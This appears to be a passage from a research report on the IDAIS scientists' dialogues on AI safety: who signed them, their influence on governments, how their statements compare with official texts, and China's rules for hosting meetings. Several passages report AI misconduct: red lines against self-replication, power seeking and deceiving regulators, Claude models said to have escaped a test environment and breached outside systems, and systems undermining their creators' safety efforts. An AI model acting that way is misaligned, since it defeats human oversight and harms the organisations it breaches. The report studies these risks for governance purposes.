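Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's IMDA is the clearest case of a serving official. She signed the Venice statement, which asks states to require developers to prove that their most capable systems are safe. Her signature weakens the claim that officials will not sign ambitious texts, but does not refute it. Singapore is not party to the rivalry between the United States and China, so Ong had less reason than an American or Chinese official to fear that signing would look like a concession. It is unclear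 whether she took part in the first day's discussions or joined with the policymakers on the second.

Karine Perset of the OECD signed the Oxford statement. She is the only one of the 19 signatories listed without an affiliation in CHAI's press release. That would be consistent with her signing in a private capacity, but CHAI did not explain the omission. IDAIS later added her OECD post, along with an MIT professorship probably copied by mistake from the entry above hers.

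Kwok-Yan Lam may have signed the Beijing text as an academic rather than as head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, because the organisers have replaced old titles with newer ones. For example, they list Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University for the Oxford meeting, but CHAI listed her at the University of Toronto at the time.

Two signatories of the Shanghai statement, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that could work with foreign AI safety institutes, describes CAICT as a think tank "housed within" the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT is therefore closer to the state than a government-funded laboratory like BAAI is. Wei and Hu are officials if the term covers everyone on a ministry's staff, but if the test is the work they do, they are probably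 researchers at a quasi-official body.

The Venice list also includes Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the joint European standards committee on AI. He is not a government employee, but regulators rely on such committees for technical detail.

Former officials appear on all four lists. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Robinson signed only in Venice, and the former British official Sana Khareghani signed only at Oxford. Nobody is listed as a serving American official.

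Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but is not listed as a signatory. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Venice statement after taking part remotely.

### British officials in Beijing

Soon after the Beijing meeting, AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, reported that 24 experts had signed, including "UK government officials". The list IDAIS later published also has 24 names but includes no British officials. The two signatories with British academic posts, Robert Trager and Toby Ord, work at the University of Oxford.

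The newsletter's writer may have made a mistake, for instance by counting British officials who attended without signing. Officials may instead have signed and later withdrawn their names, but the matching totals make this less likely, since the organisers would have had to add exactly as many new names as they removed.

The organisers' records are not exact enough to settle the matter. A second IDAIS page, which shows the statements each person signed, gives 25 signatories for Beijing. The extra name is Conor McGurk, co-founder of the Safe AI Forum. The page also adds Ya-Qin Zhang and the computer scientist Dawn Song to the Venice signatories. Only a copy of the Beijing list from March 2024 could show who was right.

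If the newsletter was right, employees of a large Western government signed a text calling for prohibitions on AI development. Their signatures would be stronger evidence than Ong's that officials can accept bold wording, at least when they sign as individuals.

### Whether "Track 2" describes the series

The organisers' announcements call IDAIS a gathering of scientists and do not use the diplomatic label "Track 2". Whether that label fits depends on the meeting and often on the session.

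The Oxford meeting was Track 2 if staff of international organisations do not count as officials. The first day in Beijing was also Track 2 if the published list is complete. The second day was closer to Track 1.5 because scientists and serving officials discussed the dangers of AI together. IDAIS describes an exchange of views, whereas a briefing at which officials only listened would hardly count as a dialogue.

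Whether the Venice dialogue was Track 2 depends on whether Ong took part in the discussions. For Shanghai, it depends on whether CAICT researchers count as officials. For London, Tsinghua mentions only scientists and governance experts among the drafters, which fits Track 2.

IDAIS is more accurately described as a Track 2 drafting process with Track 1.5 sessions attached to some meetings. Calling the whole series "Track 2" leaves out those sessions, which convenors might most want to copy. It also makes the series look like evidence for excluding officials, even though the organisers three times arranged for the scientists to meet officials or policymakers within days of drafting.

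### Why the organisers work this way

The organisers have not published their reasons for drafting first and briefing officials later. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* states the organisation's aim, "to drive global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks", but does not discuss how the organisation runs its meetings.

The guide by Guest and colleagues comes closest to an explanation, because Heide was one of its three authors. It is dated 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford press release, which named Heide as press contact. Its case for dialogues without official representatives probably reflects how he thought about the series at the start. However, it does not recommend briefing officials at the end of a meeting. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, and treated a public text as optional.

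On that view, a formal briefing is useful but not essential, which might explain why the organisers held one at some meetings and apparently not at others. The change from the guide to the Beijing meeting may also have had a practical cause, since senior officials were available there and BAAI was well placed to invite them. The organisers have not said who chose the officials.

Briefing officials in China also increases the risk of the political backlash the guide warned about. An American scientist who presents policy proposals to senior Chinese officials is easier to accuse of dealing improperly with an adversary than one who only talks to Chinese scientists. Inviting American officials to a similar briefing would reduce this risk and make the communication of proposals to governments less one-sided.

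The Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, has published a broader argument for letting scientists lead. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute, argues in Noema that commercial investment and national security concerns have given control of AI to "the most ambitious and least cautious". He believes that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can restore the balance. Chatham House says that scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than political leaders are.

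These are reasons for scientists to write the text, but they would apply equally if a few officials listened to the discussion. Not all the signatories are "disinterested", either. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. These signatories may make the proposals more credible to industry, but they have a commercial stake in what governments decide. If company staff can sign without compromising the text's independence, a convenor needs another reason to exclude a regulator.

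### Evidence of influence on governments

A government document that cites a statement or adopts its recommendations would be clear evidence of transmission. There is a precedent in biology. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to propose safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Guest and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries adopted recommendations from the scientists' summary statement.

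Nothing comparable has come to light for IDAIS. The evidence consists of statements by the organisers, reports by journalists, and facts about the signatories that fit several explanations.

FAR.AI reported that Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". It did not name or quote any of them, and no official Chinese account of the meeting has confirmed it. Even if the report is accurate, the officials had little reason to be critical, because they were speaking to prominent foreign guests and nobody had asked them to sign the statement or act on it.

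Senior officials' attendance may be more informative than what they said. The Financial Times took their participation as a sign of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". That assessment is independent of the organisers, but it is a journalist's interpretation. A government may welcome a forum because it provides useful information, or because hosting it improves the country's reputation, without intending to adopt the proposals.

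After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang made the strongest claim about the dialogues' influence, saying that governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" when making policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, as a senior Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. But he is also one of the series' four founders, and he made the claim in FAR.AI's own announcement. He did not name a policy or regulation, so outsiders cannot check whether officials adopted ideas from the statements, cited them internally or only kept them on file.

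Two events in China within six months of the Beijing briefing are compatible with his claim. Tobin reported that in July 2024 a major Communist Party meeting called for a system to regulate AI safety, and that in September a Chinese standards group published an AI safety framework. She did not link either event to IDAIS, and Chinese officials had other sources for the same ideas.

Their interest in the subject also predated the series. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, traces the first hint of concern about frontier AI safety in Chinese policy discussions to September 2021, two years before the Oxford meeting, when an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI. Carnegie has a link to the series, because its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement in September 2024, but its finding makes it harder to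 credit IDAIS with China's attention to these risks.

On 24 March 2024, about two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, discussed AI governance at the China Development Forum, where Chinese officials meet foreign experts and business leaders. According to AI Safety in China, he acknowledged that AI might exceed human abilities in some areas and threaten humanity's common interests, but he announced no new official position. This is only weak evidence that the meeting had no immediate influence, because ministries rarely change policy in two weeks and it is not known whether Wu or his staff attended the briefing.

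The same newsletter describes a more promising route, in which two signatories of the Beijing statement took related arguments to a forum where officials gather, without needing the organisers to arrange a briefing. Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's founding chairman, spoke in or close to the same session as Wu's keynote. He warned of global catastrophes and called for preventing AI from crossing red lines. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, called for better cooperation on AI between China and the United States. Both might have said the same things if the Beijing meeting had never happened.

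At a roundtable that month, Zhang HongJiang supported spending at least 10 or 15% of AI research and development funds on safety, although he had signed IDAIS statements calling for a third. This fits the argument that unofficial dialogues produce bolder texts. It also suggests that a government may hear a weaker version when the signatories speak for themselves at home.

Personal connections like these make it hard to separate the influence of the series from that of its members. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Fu Ying among the influential figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions that represents China abroad and advises its government. Someone in that position can raise an idea with officials at any time. IDAIS may have given her new arguments and foreign allies, or she may have brought existing Chinese concerns to IDAIS, and the published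 statements cannot show which.

Outside China, the best-documented contact is with Singapore. Ong and Lam signed the Venice statement, and SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025) lists Heide as a contributor to the Singapore government's conference on AI. The organisers therefore had access to people who shape policy there, and at least one serving official had publicly agreed with their proposals. Singapore later convened its own scientific exchanges on AI safety. But it was already active in international AI policy, and a list of contributors does not show that its government acted on an IDAIS text.

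## What scientists wrote and what governments signed

Influence on governments is hard to trace, but anyone can judge how bold the texts are by reading them. If leaving officials out produces bolder wording, the IDAIS statements should call for more than government documents issued at about the same time. They mostly do, although the gap varies between parts of the texts and had narrowed by 2026.

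### Oxford and Bletchley

The first IDAIS statement nearly matches a declaration that governments issued a day later. The scientists met from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, and published their statement on 31 October. On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Both groups were concerned with the most capable general-purpose models.

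| Point | Oxford scientists | Bletchley governments |
|---|---|---|
| Worst risk named | AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" within decades | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional |
| Main duty | Register models, submit to independent audits, shut down systems that cross red lines | Be open about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities |
| Who bears it | Developers, under the supervision of regulators | All actors, but especially frontier developers |
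| Threshold | Registration above a level of capability | None |
| Money | A third of developers' AI research and development (R&D) spending, and at least the same proportion from government agencies | No figure |
| Enforcement | Mandatory registration; developers must satisfy regulators during training and before release | None; approaches may differ between countries |

The scientists and the governments were closest in describing the danger. The governments acknowledged "unintended issues of control" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The scientists feared that AI would help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. Both also wanted an international network for safety research.

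On duties, the governments asked for much less than the scientists did. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency", and they used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Such phrases let each government decide how far a commitment applies to it. The scientists used neither phrase, but they left difficult details open. They did not put a number on the capability threshold, list the red lines or say who would order a shutdown.

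The Chinese version of the Oxford statement, which CHAI published beside the English one, is firmer in places. It says that AI will pose an existential risk, where the English says only that it "may", and it states explicitly that developers must obtain regulators' approval. These differences may be accidents of translation, but they do not suggest that the Chinese signatories needed a softer text for readers at home.

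The gap between Oxford and Bletchley could have causes other than the presence of officials. The scientists were recommending what others should do, while the governments were mostly describing what they would do. The scientists could also issue their statement even if someone refused to sign it. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 experts attended and only some signed. The British hosts could less easily have gone ahead without China or the United States.

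The summit's second day suggests that membership matters. A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies met without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated, and wanted tests before and after release. Government representatives took part on both days, so their presence cannot explain why the second day's text went further. The smaller, more like-minded group is a more likely reason. The format may also have helped, since the second day's text was a chair's summary.

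The Bletchley Declaration is also a Track 1 text. A regulator who joined a scientists' meeting in a private capacity would have less reason to qualify every clause of its statement and no power to block it. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much a few officials would weaken a Track 1.5 statement.

### The red lines from Beijing

In March 2024 the scientists supplied the list of red lines that was missing from the Oxford text. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

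- **Replication and improvement:** a system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Creating a different system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- **Power seeking:** a system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons:** a system must not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
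- **Cyberattacks:** a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- **Deception:** a system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" weaken the list, even though the scientists drafted it before they met the officials. Some of these qualifiers have a technical reason. Without "substantially", a ban on helping weapons designers might cover a chatbot that explains basic chemistry, because that gives them a little help.

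The qualifiers are still open to dispute. In 2026 Anthropic found three incidents in which one of its Claude models had escaped a test environment and breached an outside organisation's systems, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Under the Beijing wording, someone would have to decide whether a model able to do this could also cause "serious" losses.

The scientists were bolder about enforcement. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. International auditors would check each country's regulations, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. At Oxford, the scientists had proposed no penalty for states.

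On 21 March 2024, ten days after the meeting ended, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI that the United States had introduced and that China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the resolution's safety provisions cover testing, third-party reporting of misuse, risk management and information sharing. The newsletter calls the resolution the minimum on which all countries agree. The comparison with this resolution has the same weakness as the one with Bletchley, but to a greater degree, because so many governments were involved.

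The newsletter also points out that the Beijing statement is not binding, so the signatures from Zhipu AI and ByteDance did not commit either company to any concrete safety measure. A company head can more easily sign a demanding text if it would not affect the company until regulators acted.

### Money for safety research

The spending demand is the easiest part of the statements to compare because it was a number from the start. At Oxford, the scientists asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. In Beijing, they repeated the one-third figure for both.

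Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, did not repeat the one-third figure. It proposed global funds for independent research on safety and verification, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI R&D spending. This is not necessarily a retreat, because the two demands are not directly comparable. The earlier figure applied to the budgets of developers and government funders and included developers' own safety work, while the Venice funds would pay only for independent research. Neither the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement nor the London text specifies a share.

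Zhang HongJiang signed a joint text calling for a third of AI R&D spending, then publicly supported 10 or 15%. The gap is a rough measure of how much a signatory's own position can differ from a joint text. For a company that spends $300 million a year on AI R&D, a third would be $100 million, while Zhang's figure would be between $30 million and $45 million.

He said "at least", so he did not strictly contradict the statements. He also supported his figure by noting that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their R&D budgets on safety, which would support a much higher share. Ya-Qin Zhang has also publicly called for a minimum share below a third.

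There are at least two explanations. Signatories accept a joint statement as a whole and may privately think one of its numbers is too high. They may also choose a figure that a domestic audience will take seriously. Zhang HongJiang gave his figure at a roundtable published by a media platform that professors founded, and no official is reported to have taken part. If he was moderating his view, the publicity alone may have led him to.

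### Emergency agreements from Venice

In Venice the scientists turned to the institutions that would apply red lines. One of the three processes they proposed was a set of emergency preparedness agreements. National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, or warning signs that trigger a response.

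The second proposal was a safety assurance framework. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but for those above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Independent experts would audit the evidence, and monitoring would continue after release.

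The third was research into ways for states to verify what developers, and perhaps other states, say about their systems. These could include outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Without them, a government that agreed to a red line would have to trust its rivals to respect it.

Some of the Venice wording is softer than in the earlier texts. The international community "should consider" the three processes, and states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before a developer continues training. But the scientists also wanted states eventually to set up an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, which is at least as ambitious as anything in the Beijing text.

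The clause on preventing development stayed in even though Ong Chen Hui, the Singaporean regulator, signed the text. The softer verbs might reflect her caution, but they might equally reflect the larger number of signatories or the difficulty of designing new institutions.

### Shanghai and London

By July 2025 the scientists were describing some dangers as present, writing in Shanghai that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the Shanghai statement more urgent than earlier ones, which had placed the risks largely in the future. That assessment is not independent, because Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

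The Shanghai signatories called for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines". In the IDAIS summary, these red lines concern actions that AI must never take, and an international body would coordinate standards and verification. Three of the Beijing red lines instead concerned what a system is able to do. A model that could break into a bank's computers but never tried would cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but not a line about actions. The Shanghai approach therefore seems to permit more powerful models, though a government may find it easier to accept.

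The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after the scientists finished, and it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to Concordia, the plan includes risk assessments, emergency response, more investment in safety research, and shared platforms for safety testing, with countries recognising each other's results. The plan overlaps considerably with the scientists' text on testing and research, but unlike that text, the safety provisions Concordia lists set no red lines. Concordia could not identify any government body responsible for carrying out these provisions.

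The London statement of April 2026 is the best test of whether scientists moderate themselves, because there is no report that officials attended the meeting. In the full text, published by Tsinghua University, the signatories do not mention existential risk or red lines. They refer to loss of control only near the end, as one of several future risks. Their main concern is that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals will use AI for cyberattacks and, somewhat later, for biological attacks.

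Governments can accept this framing fairly easily because they already oppose such people. The signatories expected non-state actors to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, but they did not ask states to limit their own use of AI in cyberattacks. This position is milder than the Beijing text's.

The remedies, however, are more specific than before. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model that reached one would have to undergo testing, and the developer might have to delay its release. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to lay this down, because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They also proposed:

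- identity checks for users of the most capable models, with early access for trusted defenders so that they can repair weaknesses first;
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids;
- tiers of oversight for models with dangerous biological capabilities, similar to the safety levels for laboratories;
- filtering of hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which developers cannot recall.

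The London statement is therefore milder in its aims and more practical in its methods. A legal duty to delay a release goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration but falls short of the Beijing prohibitions. The scientists may have moderated their proposals because they wanted governments to listen. The change could also follow from the subject of the meeting, which was attacks that use AI, whereas the Shanghai meeting was about deception. The organisers have not explained why they chose that subject. There was also more evidence about cyberattacks by 2026, which may have helped the scientists propose more exact remedies.

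Serving officials were soon writing about cyberattacks with similar urgency. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. According to Inside Privacy's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Statement Regarding AI-Related Shifts in Cybersecurity Risks*, they urged organisations to improve their defences. The London scientists, by contrast, had put much of the burden on the companies that build the models.

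Chinese official language changed too. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) called for keeping AI under human control at all times and warned of threats to critical infrastructure. At the conference, held in July, Xi Jinping made his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on Chinese technology policy. It is unclear whether he meant what safety researchers mean by the term. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published a day before the speech, suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Even so, Xi gave the subject more public prominence than the scientists in London had three months earlier.

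### Texts from mixed groups

Comparing scientists with governments leaves out mixed groups, which are closer to what a Track 1.5 dialogue would bring together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) synthesises the views of more than 100 conference participants, including staff of Singapore's digital ministry and of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, who contributed in their individual capacities. It covers technical research but not policy research, so it contains few demands that an official would need to soften. It shows that officials and scientists can agree on a detailed research agenda, but not how they would treat a proposed prohibition.

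Former officials helped write a more political text. In October 2025, American and Chinese delegations met in Beijing for the eighth round of a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans. The two sides set out their recommendations in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which also covers semiconductors, rare earths and wireless networks.

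The delegations were cautious about regulating developers and did not propose capability thresholds, mandatory audits or reserving a share of spending for safety. They called for a "minimally viable" framework of global governance and thought that making the two countries' testing methods compatible was more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Part of the difficulty was that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and does not exactly match the American use of either term.

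The delegations asked China and the United States to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also asked the two governments to jointly promote red lines for AI safety at the United Nations and elsewhere, and to set up a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control. They wanted this dialogue to be free from "bilateral pressures".

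The ban on cyberattacks would restrict the two states' own conduct, and the London scientists did not attempt such a restriction six months later. People with government experience can therefore be bolder than scientists on some questions. But the delegations also included executives and industry representatives, and much of the agreement concerns trade and commercial cooperation. The delegations' leniency towards developers may have come more from these commercial interests than from the former officials, none of whom had to answer to a government for signing.

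## Chinese partner institutions: state ties and prior approval

A Chinese scientist who holds no government post may still have to answer to the government for attending a dialogue. Most of the Chinese institutions that help run AI safety dialogues are funded or supervised by the state, or need its permission to host foreigners. Excluding Chinese officials therefore does not remove the state's influence, which varies with the partner institution and with what the authorities have to approve.

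### The partner institutions

BAAI, the government-funded laboratory that co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, develops AI models and tests them for safety, and it has worked with Singapore to look for weaknesses in AI systems. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that several Chinese panellists at BAAI's June 2024 conference welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. BAAI is now on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. An American convenor who partners with BAAI may therefore run into difficulties with the US government as well as the Chinese government.

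The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-host of the 2025 IDAIS meeting, is "state-backed", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is known for the "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability. In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, publicly praised the principle. The laboratory also published a risk framework for AI developers that month, and a follow-up report tested 18 leading models against the framework's red lines and early-warning indicators.

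The other co-host in 2025 was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which shares its name with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi in Chinese). Singer and colleagues do not discuss its funding or supervision, so its independence is hard to judge.

Tsinghua University has several institutes that take part in dialogues, and its staff include two of the four founders of IDAIS. Singer and colleagues note that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. They also describe academics as a main route by which policy ideas reach China's leaders. Three people at Tsinghua show what this means in practice:

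- Yao, who heads its College of AI, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping.
- Xue Lan, who heads the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms for AI.
- Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks.

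CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests models, advises on policy and helps write standards. It also promotes voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. CAICT's dean, Yu Xiaohui, warned in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other bodies. It first appeared in public in February 2025, at a Paris event hosted by I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. China had been left out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the association as a bid to be included in international discussions of AI safety. Geopolitechs'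 *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network "without a secretariat or executive body". Singer and colleagues found no sign that it has its own staff or budget, and its address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua.

Fu Ying said at the outset that CnAISDA had government support. According to Concordia AI, an official first confirmed this publicly in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng of the NDRC spoke at a session the association had organised. It is still unclear which ministry backs the association and what that ministry expects in return.

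The label "Track 2" can mean little on the Chinese side. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), has taken part in Track 2 dialogues on the digital economy. Its staff may not count as officials, but they work for an institute under the same ministry as CAICT. CCID also provides services to the military industry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association.

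Concordia AI, based in Beijing, is the main non-state convenor. It hosted an AI safety forum at the 2025 World AI Conference and co-hosted a workshop there on early warning and crisis coordination. The other hosts were the Carnegie Endowment, two groups at Oxford, and Tsinghua's CISS and I-AIIG. Workshop participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations, and spoke under the Chatham House Rule.

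Concordia's independence is limited, however. It wrote the risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its forum was part of a conference that China's premier opened. A foreign convenor that works with Concordia avoids a formal partnership with a state body, but will probably meet many of the people it would have met through one.

### Permission to hold a meeting in China

Chinese universities and research institutes need permission to host an international meeting, even if no official attends. This requirement goes back to a joint directive from the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences cites in its own rules. The Ministry of Education issued detailed rules for universities in 2006, and Changzhou University (2025) still bases its procedure on them.

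The China University of Mining and Technology (CUMT) restates the ministry's rules in CUMT's *在华举办国际会议管理办法的实施细则*. Universities may not approve their own meetings. The ministry approves ordinary ones, and the State Council approves major ones after the ministry has reviewed them. A meeting is major if any of these apply:

- it concerns China's core interests, major sensitive issues or important international questions;
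- a foreign minister of full rank or above, or a former head of state or government, will attend;
- the organisers are inviting Chinese party or state leaders;
- it has at least 100 foreign guests or 400 participants in the social sciences, or 300 and 800 in the natural sciences;
- it is a general or special assembly of a UN body or another important international organisation.

An IDAIS meeting is far too small to count as major by size. It could count as major because of its subject, since extreme risks from AI are arguably an "important international question", a term CUMT does not define. Even an ordinary meeting may need more than the ministry's approval, because the ministry must consult the Foreign Ministry or other departments in writing if the meeting touches on sensitive or ideological issues or on Taiwan, or if the organisers invite foreign journalists, certain diplomats or "sensitive"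 people (the example given is American and European legislators).

Tsinghua University's *国际会议正式报批管理*, a guide for staff who want to hold such a meeting, shows how an application proceeds:

1. The organiser enters the topics, agenda, sponsors and purpose in an online form, with the name, nationality, employer and position of each foreign participant and similar details for Chinese ones.
2. The department's foreign affairs staff check the application, and its leaders then review it for foreign affairs and for secrecy.
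3. The university's international office reviews it and may ask other offices, such as the propaganda department, to approve it too.
4. The international office sends the application to the higher authority.
5. Once permission arrives, the organiser may announce the meeting. Until then, nobody at the university may promise to hold it.
6. Afterwards, the organiser submits a summary.

Reviewers at each stage can return or stop the application. After approval, organisers generally have to reapply at least two months before the original meeting date if they want to change the meeting's name, theme, size, place or date.

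Some Chinese universities also check the foreign convenor. If a foreign non-governmental organisation attends or sponsors a meeting at Tsinghua, the organiser must describe the organisation in the application and later file a separate notice. CUMT asks about a foreign organisation's charter, political background and "attitude to China". An organisation like the Safe AI Forum would probably face such checks if it co-hosted a dialogue at a Chinese university.

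Waiting times vary; Peking University, for example, requires applications at least three months before the meeting. At East China Normal University (ECNU) in Shanghai, the party's propaganda department must sign the application before it goes to the ministry (ECNU, *申请举办国际会议程序*). Learned societies follow separate rules issued by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST). These rules let CAST approve ordinary scientific meetings itself and make the organisers responsible for "ideological security" (CAST, 2023).

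| Institution | Notice for an ordinary meeting | Notice for a major meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | 3 months before the organiser announces or promises it | 4 months before the organiser announces or promises it |
| Peking University | 4 months before it starts | 5 months before it starts |
| ECNU | 2 months | 5 months |
| CAST societies | 1 month | 3 months |

Universities must usually also list their meetings in an annual plan. Peking University exempts small natural science meetings with fewer than 30 foreign guests from this requirement, but they still need permission. An IDAIS meeting might qualify, although IDAIS statements are as much about policy as about science.

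These periods would leave the organizers of a dialogue series little time to respond to events. If Peking University had hosted the Beijing meeting of 10 March 2024, it would have had to apply by about 10 November 2023, three weeks after the Oxford meeting ended.

The rules also differ on whether a meeting between only two countries counts as international. Tsinghua counts such meetings, and CUMT lists bilateral meetings among those that the ministry approves. But *在我省举办国际会议界定标准*, a provincial definition published by Nanjing Forestry University, classes a meeting with participants from only two countries as "bilateral" and excludes it from the procedure for international conferences. A purely US–China dialogue might therefore face different paperwork depending on where it takes place.

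### How the rules treat officials

Chinese rules give organisers a reason to leave out foreign officials. Peking University's School of International Studies, an obvious host for a policy dialogue, in principle does not invite serving foreign officials, military personnel, diplomats posted to China, or current and former political leaders. An organiser who needs one must make a separate request to the university and the ministry, according to the school's *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019). A Track 1.5 meeting there would therefore be harder to arrange than a Track 2 meeting.

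Inviting former officials instead of serving ones does not always avoid the problem. Tsinghua treats a high-level meeting as major if the organisers invite a foreign vice minister or an important official of an international organisation, whether current or former. If Tsinghua had hosted the Venice dialogue, the attendance of Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, could have sent the application to the State Council.

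The restrictions on Chinese officials are narrower. A meeting counts as major if a national leader is invited, but the published criteria do not include attendance by a vice minister or a department head. The criteria therefore do not explain why Chinese officials met the IDAIS scientists separately instead of joining the discussions.

### Monitoring and the Chatham House Rule

Organisers of meetings at Tsinghua must check the participants and the content of papers beforehand. If the subject is sensitive, Chinese speakers need a certificate from their employers that their papers contain nothing secret or sensitive. The organisers also sign a pledge to keep track of what speakers say during the meeting and to report any leak of secrets or sensitive content promptly to the university's secrecy and international offices.

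This duty to report can conflict with the Chatham House Rule. A foreign guest may think a remark will stay anonymous when the host could have to report it. A Chinese guest is more likely to know about the pledge and to speak accordingly. Excluding officials would not solve this, because the academic who organised the meeting has the duty to report.

The pledge is mainly about secrecy, and discussing a published paper on deception by AI systems would not normally reveal a state secret. The term "sensitive content" is vaguer than "state secret". No public record shows how often organisers report anything, or whether anyone at an AI safety dialogue has been reported.

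Much else about prior approval is undocumented. Neither Tsinghua nor CUMT requires organisers to submit a consensus statement for approval. Tsinghua does require a secrecy check of papers and other materials exchanged at a meeting, which might cover a draft statement, but Tsinghua does not specify this. The written rules therefore focus more on vetting guests and topics than on vetting the final wording.

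It is also unclear which rules applied to the IDAIS meetings in China. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are not universities, and presumably seek approval from whichever government body supervises them. The organisers have published no application or permit. It is even less clear which rules apply to Concordia AI, because the university procedures do not cover independent organisations.

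### Permission to travel abroad

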